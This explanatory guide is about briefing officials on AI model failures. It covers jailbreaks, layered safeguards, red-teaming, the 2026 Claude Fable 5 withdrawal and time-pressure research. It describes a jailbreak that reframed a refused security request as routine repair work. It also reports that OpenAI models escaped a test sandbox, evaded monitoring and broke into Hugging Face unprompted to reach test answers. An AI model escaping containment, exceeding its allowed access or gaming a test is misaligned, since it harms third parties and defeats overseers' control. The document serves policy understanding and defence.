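# Explaining AI model failures to officials who must decide quickly

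## What a crisis briefing about an AI model has to explain

In a crisis briefing about an AI model, technical people explain the model's failure, often within hours, to an official who has the power to act on it but no specialist knowledge of AI. The official may be a minister, an agency head or a regulator. The briefer may work for the company that built the model, a government testing body or the official's own department. Most of these models are large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text to answer questions and write software. Many also work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

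The US government needed several such briefings within a four-month period in 2026. In April the subject was a new model unusually good at breaking into software. In June it was a reported way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic. In July it was a break-in that models from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had carried out by themselves.

### Who briefs whom

The developer's staff usually know the model best, so they are the obvious people to give the briefing. OpenAI briefed the Trump administration on the July break-in before it told the public, according to an unnamed source in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fox Business reported in *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also received a briefing. An adviser in that position often has to relay the explanation to the person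 who will decide, so it has to stay accurate through at least one retelling.

Governments also employ evaluators, chiefly at the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who test models and can check a developer's account. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework under which companies may submit a model for up to 30 days of government review before release, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. An evaluator who has already worked with a model for weeks will know it much better when a crisis begins than one who is new to it.

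Officials may learn of an incident before the model's developer does. People familiar with the July investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the break-in only after the FBI had heard of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Fox Business instead reported that OpenAI's team found the unusual activity itself, though the victim had already begun to contain it. No federal rule required OpenAI to report the incident. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien add in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that it probably fell below the reporting thresholds of the state laws, so what policymakers learned depended on what the companies chose to disclose.

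In a crisis, the briefer has to speak before the facts are in, whereas an ordinary technical report comes out after testing has finished and its readers have time to ask questions. Ten days after OpenAI's first announcement, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) relayed the company's finding that the incident had affected more outside organisations than it first reported. The decision may also be hard to reverse. The export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for every user on June 12, 2026 stayed in force until June 30. Waiting is risky too, since an automated attack can carry out tens of thousands of actions in a couple of days.

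### Four kinds of failure

"The AI model failed" can describe events that have almost nothing in common. An official may face any of four.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from giving dangerous help or taking dangerous actions. In April 2026, testers at the AI Security Institute took six hours to find a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked across many kinds of forbidden request, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

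An agent may act outside its task. In the July case, as Covino and colleagues reconstruct it, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them in a sandbox, an environment with tightly restricted outside access. The models found an unknown software flaw, got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, because the answers to the test might be there. Nobody had told them to do this. A briefer who reported that "the safeguards failed" would have misled the official, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to see their full ability. The sandbox failed, and so did the monitoring that should have caught the escape.

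People may rely on output that is simply false. On October 24, 2025 West Midlands Police, in England, gave a local safety group a report on supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. It cited a 2023 match against West Ham United that never took place. The chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, told the home secretary that one interviewee had traced the error to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The chief constable had denied to Parliament that the force used AI; he later admitted it in a letter, as Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* recounts. Computing also tied the false match to the decision to keep the club's fans out, but the dates complicate that. The group had given its advice on October 16, after an oral briefing without the error, and wanted the written report for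 a fresh review. (Cooke did think that the commanders already had the inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban.)

Finally, a model may turn out to have a capability that nobody expected. Anthropic had not trained Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks. Its skill at attacking software arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic's own researchers, called the change over earlier models a "step-change" and gave it as a main reason for limiting the release. The AI Security Institute ran its own tests and also found a step up, though in a field that was already improving fast (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). On April 7, the day Anthropic announced the model, the US Treasury secretary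 and the chair of the Federal Reserve called the heads of the largest banks to a meeting at short notice, as Bloomberg reported in *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The officials now had to brief others about attacks that had not yet happened.

Different events need different remedies. A developer can often patch a jailbreak, but a patch would not have helped the safety group in Birmingham, which needed a correct report, or the banks, which needed time to repair their systems.

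### How a safeguarded model works

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work, while Claude Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is available to the public. Safeguards therefore restrict users' access to the dangerous ability without removing it from the model, which officials easily miss.

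The innermost safeguard is part of the model's training. The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests, much as it trains the model to be polite or to write working code. This produces a strong tendency to refuse, but unusual prompts can sometimes overcome it.

The developer surrounds the model with safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs and block those that look harmful. To build its classifiers, Anthropic wrote a set of rules in ordinary language and used them to generate artificial training examples. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. Anthropic reports that the first generation of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. When a classifier stops a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and a less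 capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

Monitoring happens after the model has responded, when the developer searches records of past use for patterns of misuse. It cannot retract an answer, but it can expose a campaign that no single request would reveal. Anthropic also lists access controls, which determine who may use a model. Security engineers call this layering "defense in depth". Each layer has weaknesses, but an attacker has to get through all of them. "A jailbreak got past the classifier" is therefore only part of the explanation a briefer needs to give, because another layer may still have stopped the attack.

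The drawbacks of classifiers fall mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. Many computer security requests are dual use, meaning that the same words could come from a defender looking for a flaw to fix or an attacker looking for a way in. The classifier usually has no information about who sent the request, so the developer must decide how suspicious a request has to look before it is blocked. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard wrongly blocks or flags. Because the great majority of requests are harmless, even lowering the threshold slightly can catch many ordinary users for each additional attacker.

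*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of Anthropic's classifiers, tuned for maximum strength, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Later versions did much better, but Anthropic still has to choose how strict to make them. For Fable 5, it set a wider "safety margin" than for any earlier model, knowingly blocking requests that were probably benign. It has since adjusted the biology classifier, which it says now blocks far fewer harmless questions.

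False positives can do harm during an emergency. Covino and colleagues note that safeguards on leading commercial models hindered Hugging Face's defenders while they were fighting off OpenAI's models. An official who orders a developer to "block more" may not realize that the order will also block more of the people doing the repairs.

### Robustness and the ways to test it

Robustness is how well a model and its safeguards keep working as intended under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. The main way to measure it is red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. For the 2025 tests in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find flaws. Participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tried to find a single technique that would make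 the model answer them all in detail. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

The successor study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), used eight questions. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as an answer from the same kind of model without safeguards. CNAS reports that by January 2026, testers had found no universal jailbreak of Anthropic's defences in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, although they had found lesser ones.

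A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden help, while a narrow jailbreak unblocks only one or a few specific behaviours. An attacker with a universal jailbreak can get help with one problem after another, whereas a narrow one may get them no further than the first step of an attack. A briefer who calls a jailbreak "universal" should say what range of requests it covers, because sources use the word differently. In the red-teaming studies, it meant success on every question in a short list about weapons. CNAS uses it for techniques that work even across unrelated subjects, such as a notorious prompt from ChatGPT's early days that unlocked almost anything.

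A briefing also has to use the word "narrow" carefully. Some jailbreaks reach only the safety margin, meaning they unblock help that the developer already considered probably harmless. Anthropic calls these minor and distinguishes them from narrow jailbreaks that yield something harmful. The developer decides where to draw that line, and an official may reasonably want an evaluator to review the decision.

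### Why "it can be broken" says little

Anthropic states that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. Developers have an obvious interest in lowering expectations, but there is also outside evidence for this view. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that the AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

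A crisis briefing has to explain that a model or classifier learns the boundary between acceptable and forbidden requests from examples. CNAS points out that no finite set of examples defines that boundary exactly. Better data makes the boundary more accurate, but it will still be wrong in some places, and a patient attacker can search for them.

The other is mathematical. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. He adapted the reasoning of Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic always leaves some statements undecided, and that adding axioms to settle them leaves others undecided. In Vassilev's version the guardrails take the place of the axioms, so a developer who fixes one weakness will always have another. The proof establishes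 that a successful prompt exists, but not how long an attacker would need to find it or how much harm would follow, which officials must consider when deciding how to act.

Vassilev advises developers to keep red-teaming, keep updating their guardrails and plan to recover quickly, with the aim of making new exploits more expensive to find than attackers can afford. That aim is within reach for some models and subjects and a long way off for others. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a speaker from the AI Security Institute said that investment was improving safeguards, but that all of them were still vulnerable and their robustness varied widely by subject, company and type of access.

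Every AI model can be broken, so saying that one can be is no reason to restrict it rather than another. A briefing also has to explain how severe the failure is. One jailbreak might help a user test a website's encryption, which other tools do anyway, while another might produce working ransomware. Calling a jailbreak narrow doesn't establish that it is minor. Anthropic accepts, in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, that a single output can be grave enough to demand a response even when the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable.

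### What the official needs to know

Five questions come up whichever kind of failure is on the table.

- What happened? The answer should identify the kind of failure and the layer that gave way, before any account of the mechanism. "Our models got out of a test environment and broke into another company" is enough to begin with.
- Is it still happening? Hugging Face stopped the July attack on about July 13, but OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on July 18 or 19. Covino and colleagues want Congress to ask whether the same versions of the models were also in use elsewhere inside the company. An attack can be over while its cause is still running.
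- How bad could it get? This turns on capability gain, meaning what the failure lets an attacker do that other available tools would not, and on how many people could repeat it.
- What can be done? CNAS lists measures that run from patching a jailbreak, through checking users' identities, to cutting off public access, and it adds the option of protecting the likely targets instead. Even the mildest has a price: the classifier that Anthropic trained to close the reported hole in Fable 5 also flags more harmless programming requests.
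- How sure are you? The official needs to know what the evidence is, who has checked it and what could still change. Sometimes the honest answer is that nobody can now find out. Cooke could not establish what Dutch police had told the West Midlands force about the Maccabi supporters, because nobody had recorded the video call and the officer who took notes by hand had thrown them away.

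## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration and Anthropic disagreed about nearly all of these questions and had an afternoon to settle them. Anthropic thought the problem was a small flaw in one safeguard, while officials thought it gave access to a model that the company had called too dangerous for the public. By about ten that night, Anthropic had switched off its two newest models for every customer, and Fable 5 stayed off for nineteen days.

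### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. Officials had told Anthropic that this launch would be the first test of the order, according to several sources cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

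Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its researchers were testing Fable 5 that week when they found a way past the safeguards, and they told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject. They urged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and he did so the same day. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) attributes this account to two people familiar with Amazon. Jassy also told Bessent that all the leading models worried him, but the order that followed covered only Anthropic's.

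Other accounts suggest the warning was less accidental. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

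The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, to help review the finding. The agency replied that Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), a Wired report. On Friday, June 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a series of tense calls with Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, by Bracy, summarises Politico's reporting on the calls. Officials asked Amodei to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. He declined, arguing that the bypass was narrow, and Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

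Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time. It put both models under export controls, the government's rules on which technology may go abroad. Anthropic needed a licence before it could let any foreign national use them, in any country. This requirement covered its own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

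A US official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that the order meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick told him this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Quartz (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Trump had personally authorised the restriction.

Reuters saw a copy of the letter and reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Dawn ran the report as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that he had given no specific details of his national security concern. Both accounts can be right, because Lutnick had said whom he feared, while Anthropic wanted to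 know what was wrong with its safeguards.

### What each side had as evidence

The officials' evidence came from outside Anthropic. Amazon, a large investor in the company, had little to gain from a false alarm, and the NSA had confirmed the basic point. Officials felt they had "proof", a word Bracy quotes from Politico.

The published accounts of the NSA's check give its conclusion but not its tests, so it is hard to tell what the check proved. In a post that Rozenshtein quotes, David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business reported that the jailbreak gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. The NSA may have reached those abilities, or it may only have repeated what Amazon had done.

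Katie Moussouris gives the most detailed description of Amazon's report in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She founded Luta Security, a security firm, and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. Anthropic had shown her the report and asked for her opinion. She writes that the researchers gave several Anthropic models software whose flaws they already knew, some of them public and some planted for the test. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, working by hand in several steps. Moussouris considers this everyday work for defenders, not a bypass.

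On June 30, Anthropic disclosed that in one case the model had produced code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The company had not mentioned this in its June 12 statement. The code may be what Moussouris calls a test script, since engineers usually check a repair by trying the attack it should stop. A Treasury secretary could fairly say that the model wrote an attack, even though a security engineer would consider the code a test.

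Anthropic argued from its own testing and from comparison with other models. Before the launch, its staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Amazon's finding was narrower, so it did not contradict this result. But the result was a poor opening argument for an audience that had just learned of a bypass found within three days of release.

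The comparison with other models was much more relevant, because it concerned capability gain. Anthropic said on June 12 that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. By the end of the month it had tested this more fully. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the flaws described in the report. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration.

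So nobody needed Fable 5 to do what Amazon's researchers had done with it. The comparison does not show what else the technique might have enabled Fable 5 to do on harder targets, where Haiku could not have helped. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Officials evidently believed otherwise, and neither side has published enough for an outsider to check.

Security specialists mostly took Anthropic's side. Nearly 80 of them, and later more than 100, signed an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that the other signatories had not read Amazon's report. Their letter is therefore weak evidence about this jailbreak, though it is good evidence of what AI models in general could do in June 2026.

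### Where the accounts conflict

Almost everything known about the calls comes from unnamed people with a stake in the outcome. They disagree about some basic facts.

| Point in dispute | Officials' side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the talks | Axios: officials spent hours from early Friday asking for withdrawal | Axios: the government called at 1pm with a 90-minute deadline |
| The request | Nolan: fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | Fox Business: withdraw the model, with no details of the problem |
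| The answer | Nolan: Amodei refused | Fox Business: the company never refused to fix anything |
| Reaching the company | Fox Business: staff said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach | Fox Business: there was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |

A senior White House official told Politico that export controls came only after "begging them for hours". That could be true even if the talks began at 1pm, because the 90 minutes had run out by 2:30 and the letter arrived more than four hours after the talks began. The claim that officials were already pleading early that morning does not fit a 1pm start. Phone records would settle when the talks began, but nobody has released any.

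The dispute over whether Anthropic refused may depend on the difference between fixing the model and withdrawing it. Amodei could have declined to withdraw the model while remaining willing to repair it. But in practice, a demand to fix the problem within 90 minutes was a demand to withdraw the model, because Anthropic needed more than two weeks to train a new classifier, get it through government testing and put the model back.

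Anthropic and the administration also disagree about what the government had agreed to before the launch. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic maintains that it had explicit approval to deploy Fable 5. An administration official complains in the same article that the company knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. A source close to Anthropic had earlier told Axios only that the government, after several notices, "did not object". A lack of objection is not approval, and a company that treats it as approval may later find that officials don't remember giving any.

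### Why the argument did not persuade

Part of the trouble was the way Anthropic explained itself. "It's like they just speak in different languages," a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios. The source said the company at first refused to do anything because it saw no real issue. A source close to Anthropic disputes this. Still, in its public statement that evening, the company mostly gave reasons why the finding did not matter, and it announced no repair. An official learns little about a risk when the company that stands to lose most by acting says the risk is minor.

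Another person on the administration's side said the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. That is easy to say in hindsight, but it suggests that some officials wanted to hear what Anthropic would do while Amodei was offering an analysis.

The government explained itself no better. Anthropic says it received the government's evidence only by word of mouth. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person familiar with the matter who said officials acted partly on a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It is unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic says the White House never raised the subject in these talks. If the suspicion did influence the officials, they were also worried about who already had the model while Amodei spent the afternoon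 explaining how little the jailbreak unlocked.

A clearer explanation would probably not have been enough. The NSA's specialists could understand the technical details without help. A US official told Axios that the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged Anthropic's changes inadequate even after the company's engineers had come to Washington to argue that they had already resolved the issue.

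The two sides also seem to have disagreed about how much risk was acceptable. An administration official told Axios that other models did not threaten national security because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The official said any model at that level would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first make sure its own defences were strong enough. To an official who thinks this way, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws, because the safeguards were all that separated the public from Mythos and somebody had got past them almost at once.

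Anthropic judged the failure by the model's output, which was routine. Its layered safeguards allowed for an occasional jailbreak, so a minor one did not surprise the company. It warned that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Both Anthropic's position and the government's are coherent, but the argument from other models is relevant only if risk is measured by capability gain, and the officials were measuring something closer to exposure.

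Anthropic had helped to shape the officials' thinking. It had held back Mythos in April because of the model's hacking skills, and two days before the order, Amodei had published an essay saying that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Kahn (2026) reports in *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* that an official told Politico a company cannot tell everyone its product might destroy the world and then expect the government to stay out of it.

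Some evidence points against a deep disagreement about risk. Sacks called the issue serious but said it "should be easily resolved". The administration also never said publicly how much risk it would accept, so it is hard to tell whether it was applying a considered threshold or reacting out of alarm.

The administration was also already hostile to Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to allow its models to be used for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Trump called its people "leftwing nut jobs", and Sacks had long accused it of stoking fear of AI to win favourable regulation. Anthropic met the same hostility when it tried to bring in independent support on June 12. Officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", Axios reported, and a former White House deputy chief of staff drew attention to the pronouns and the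 Democratic hat on her profile page. Officials gave little attention to her technical judgement. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

Officials also had a nonpartisan reason to distrust Anthropic. The company had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations that would receive Mythos, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic says it cut the firm off quickly when asked, but the White House says it had to threaten export controls. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that the NSA was already pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, part of the government wanted this order before there was any jailbreak to discuss,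 and explaining the jailbreak could not have removed its original reason for wanting it.

Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute played any part, and a White House official told Axios the same. The government's treatment of OpenAI gives their denials some support. OpenAI was on far better terms with the administration, and its president was the largest donor to Trump's main political fund, yet on June 26 it also restricted a new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. A pure vendetta against Anthropic is therefore unlikely. But the government made its request to OpenAI before the model's release, whereas it waited until after Anthropic's release and then issued an order with a threat of criminal penalties. The earlier quarrels may better explain why the government acted so harshly than why it was concerned.

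### What had changed by June 30

On the Saturday after the order, Anthropic put Tom Brown, a co-founder in charge of its computing capacity, and Sarah Heck, its head of policy, on the calls with Lutnick and Cairncross. Senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday and met Commerce officials on Monday. By Tuesday, June 16, the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Lutnick made the first concession on June 26, allowing Mythos 5 to go back to "certain trusted partners", more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

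By then the two sides were looking at the same evidence. Anthropic had reviewed Amazon's report together with the government and Amazon, and it had the fuller comparison with other models. It had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure needs careful handling in a briefing because it covers only one technique. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She was wrong about whether Anthropic could block it, if the company's figure is correct, but right that a fix would have a drawback, since users now face false positives.

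CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of their opinion, and it seems to conflict with the US official's account that CAISI rejected the company's first changes. Perhaps the researchers thought the safeguards were very strong but not strong enough for this model, which would again suggest a disagreement over acceptable risk.

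The company's lead negotiator had changed too. Lutnick addressed his letter of June 12 to Amodei and those of June 26 and June 30 to Brown. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that people familiar with the talks said Amodei's hands-off role had reduced friction. A source cited by Axios denied that anyone had replaced him, and said Brown was useful because he could go "line-by-line" with government specialists through how the models behave under stress. Whichever mattered more, the talks had moved from chief executives and cabinet members to people who could examine the evidence themselves.

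Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter lifting the controls listed fewer commitments. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* points out that he gave no criteria for doing so.

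### Why the government relented

Nobody outside the talks knows which of these changes was decisive. A US official told Axios that various agency heads gradually approved of the company's changes, but did not give their reasons. When Mythos 5 came back, Wingrove and Metz could not establish what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that Commerce negotiated the terms in private, without the public explanation that accompanies many of its export restrictions.

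Congress learned little more in July. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said it was the job of another part of the department, and named CAISI. He did not describe what CAISI had found by June 12. If Anthropic reports CAISI's view correctly, CAISI came to think highly of the safeguards that were in place when the order arrived.

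The new classifier fixed one vulnerability in a model that will have others, so it may not fully explain the reversal. According to press accounts in mid-June, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. They cannot have got that, so either they came to accept some risk of jailbreaks or they decided the company's other promises mattered more. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, returned to a group of government-approved users four days before Commerce cleared Fable 5. This suggests that, for Mythos at least, control over who had the model mattered more than the strength of its safeguards.

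The administration also had reasons to settle that were unrelated to the model. Allied governments were complaining that Washington could switch off their AI at will, and a long ban might have weakened confidence in the American industry. There is no direct evidence that either reason influenced Lutnick. Asked on September 1 whether he trusted Amodei, he replied, "They've done what we asked," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). He could have meant the classifier, the commitments or just a more cooperative manner.

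## Finding out what must be decided and how much the official can take in

A briefer's first job is to find out what the official must decide and by when, which actions are available, and who else is advising them. A correct explanation is of little use if it answers a different question. In the Fable 5 calls, for example, Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow while officials were asking him to withdraw the model.

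### One finding, two officials

Suppose testers find a jailbreak that makes a model help people break into computers. The public uses the model, and a health service runs a telephone helpline on it.

A regulator has several weeks to decide whether to open an inquiry, and she can close it if it proves unnecessary. She needs to know what the company tested before release and when it learned of the jailbreak. The technical details also matter, because they may show whether competent testers should have caught the problem.

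A minister must decide whether to stop the service tonight. He needs to know whether anyone is using the jailbreak now, what they could do with it before morning, and what would happen to the helpline's callers if he switched the model off. He can ask later how well the company tested the model. He also needs to hear that the company could cut off public access and leave the helpline running, which he is unlikely to ask about because he has no reason to know it is possible.

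The briefer should ask where the deadline comes from, because the minister may be able to move it. He can postpone a press conference scheduled for nine, but not an attack that will spread by nine. If delay does damage, trying too hard to get the best answer can lead to a worse result. In the experiments in *When time is money*, where waiting had a cost, people earned less when their goal was accuracy than when it was to save effort.

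Other advisers matter because they may have led the official to believe something that the briefing contradicts. If one of them has told a minister that the safeguards are gone, the briefer has to address that claim before adding anything new.

### What a deadline does to the use of information

People who are short of time work faster, ignore some of the information and may switch to a simpler way of choosing. The classic evidence is in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986), the technical report behind a 1988 journal article.

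Sixteen students at Duke University chose among four gambles at a time, each with four possible outcomes and prizes from one cent to $9.99. The screen hid every prize and probability in a box that opened only while the cursor was on it, so the researchers could record what the students looked at and for how long. The students made each choice once with no time limit and once with a 15-second limit.

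They opened boxes 35.0 times per choice on average without a limit and 16.7 times with one. With the limit, they also spent less time on each item (0.49 seconds instead of 0.67) and a slightly larger share of their time on the most likely outcome (40% instead of 37%).

The evidence that they changed how they chose is weaker. Under pressure, they weighed whole gambles one at a time less often and compared all four on a single outcome more often. The shift was small, from −0.22 to −0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1, and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, although a related measure passed it. Ten other students who had 25 seconds worked faster and opened fewer boxes but showed no sign of switching methods. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first speed up, then become more selective about what they look at, and change their method only when the pressure is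 severe. That sequence is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from two small experiments.

When time is short, a simpler method can be the right one. The researchers also simulated ten ways of choosing on a computer, with and without limits on the number of mental steps. They scored each method by how much of the possible improvement over a random pick it achieved. In one type of problem, weighing all the information scored 1.0 without a limit but only about 0.2 under the tightest limit. A cruder method, which discards any option that falls short on the most important point and then moves on to the next point, fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. Under severe pressure, a quick look at every option did better than a thorough look at some of them. A minister who hears a lot about switching the model off and nothing about the alternatives is therefore badly placed to decide, however good the detail.

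The students themselves did worse under pressure, scoring 0.48 instead of 0.62, but nearly all of the loss came in the first half of the session, before they had adapted. An official in a first AI crisis hasn't had twenty practice rounds in which to adapt.

Hurried people may look for whatever information is important, good or bad. Maule and Summers suggest this in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (2016) to explain why studies disagree about whether time pressure makes people give extra weight to bad news. Briefers often hear that it does, and the usual source is Peter Wright's 1974 paper *The harassed decision maker*. Maule and Summers report that Wright found people under time pressure concentrated on negative information and neglected the positive. Other researchers have repeated the result several times, but some have found the opposite. Maule and Summers think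 the studies differed in whether the good or the bad information was more important.

Two other studies fit this explanation. Svenson et al. asked students to choose between apartments they had rated as equally attractive. Time pressure changed their choices, apparently because they gave too much weight to drawbacks on the feature that mattered most. Hair and Bond (2018) found in four experiments that people processed bad news more thoroughly than good news only when the news concerned the features they considered most important. For other features the difference shrank or reversed. So the briefer needs to know what the official cares about most. If a minister's main fear is foreign hackers, "somebody got past the safeguards" will probably outweigh a long list of reassurances about other things.

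A short deadline can also favour an option that has already been prepared. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, ran four experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample, and pooled the results with those of four pilot studies. They tested defaults, the options that take effect unless somebody changes them, and found that a default to act influenced people more when they had less time to decide. An order to close the service, drafted in advance and waiting for a signature, may have the same advantage.

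These findings may well not apply to officials, because a student choosing a gamble risks a few dollars and no one else's safety. Maule and Summers found no earlier research on whether the laboratory effects hold for experienced managers, so they surveyed 220 experienced professionals, most of them managers or directors, about a recent rushed decision. The respondents reported six ways of coping, and some thought the pressure had helped. Their own accounts of past decisions are weaker evidence than watching them decide. Most of the gamble experiments also leave out fear. *Stressed and rushed?* (Doroc, 2026) describes new research in which stress and time pressure together made people's choices worse.

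*Risk, time pressure and selection effects* warns that many experiments on risky choices may give distorted results because some participants fail to answer in time. Such people matter a good deal in a crisis, since a minister who misses the deadline has in effect decided to leave the model running.

### How officials read evidence

Experiments on real officials mostly concern social programmes, where the usual question is whether a programme deserves funding. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) tested how much more officials value a programme when it does more good. The participants were 192 federal employees from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*.

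The measure was elasticity, the percentage change in how highly people valued a programme for each 1% change in its impact. An elasticity of 1 would mean that they valued a programme twice as highly if it did twice as much good. Officials' elasticity was 0.33, so doubling the impact would raise their valuation by only about a quarter. The public's elasticity was 0.21.

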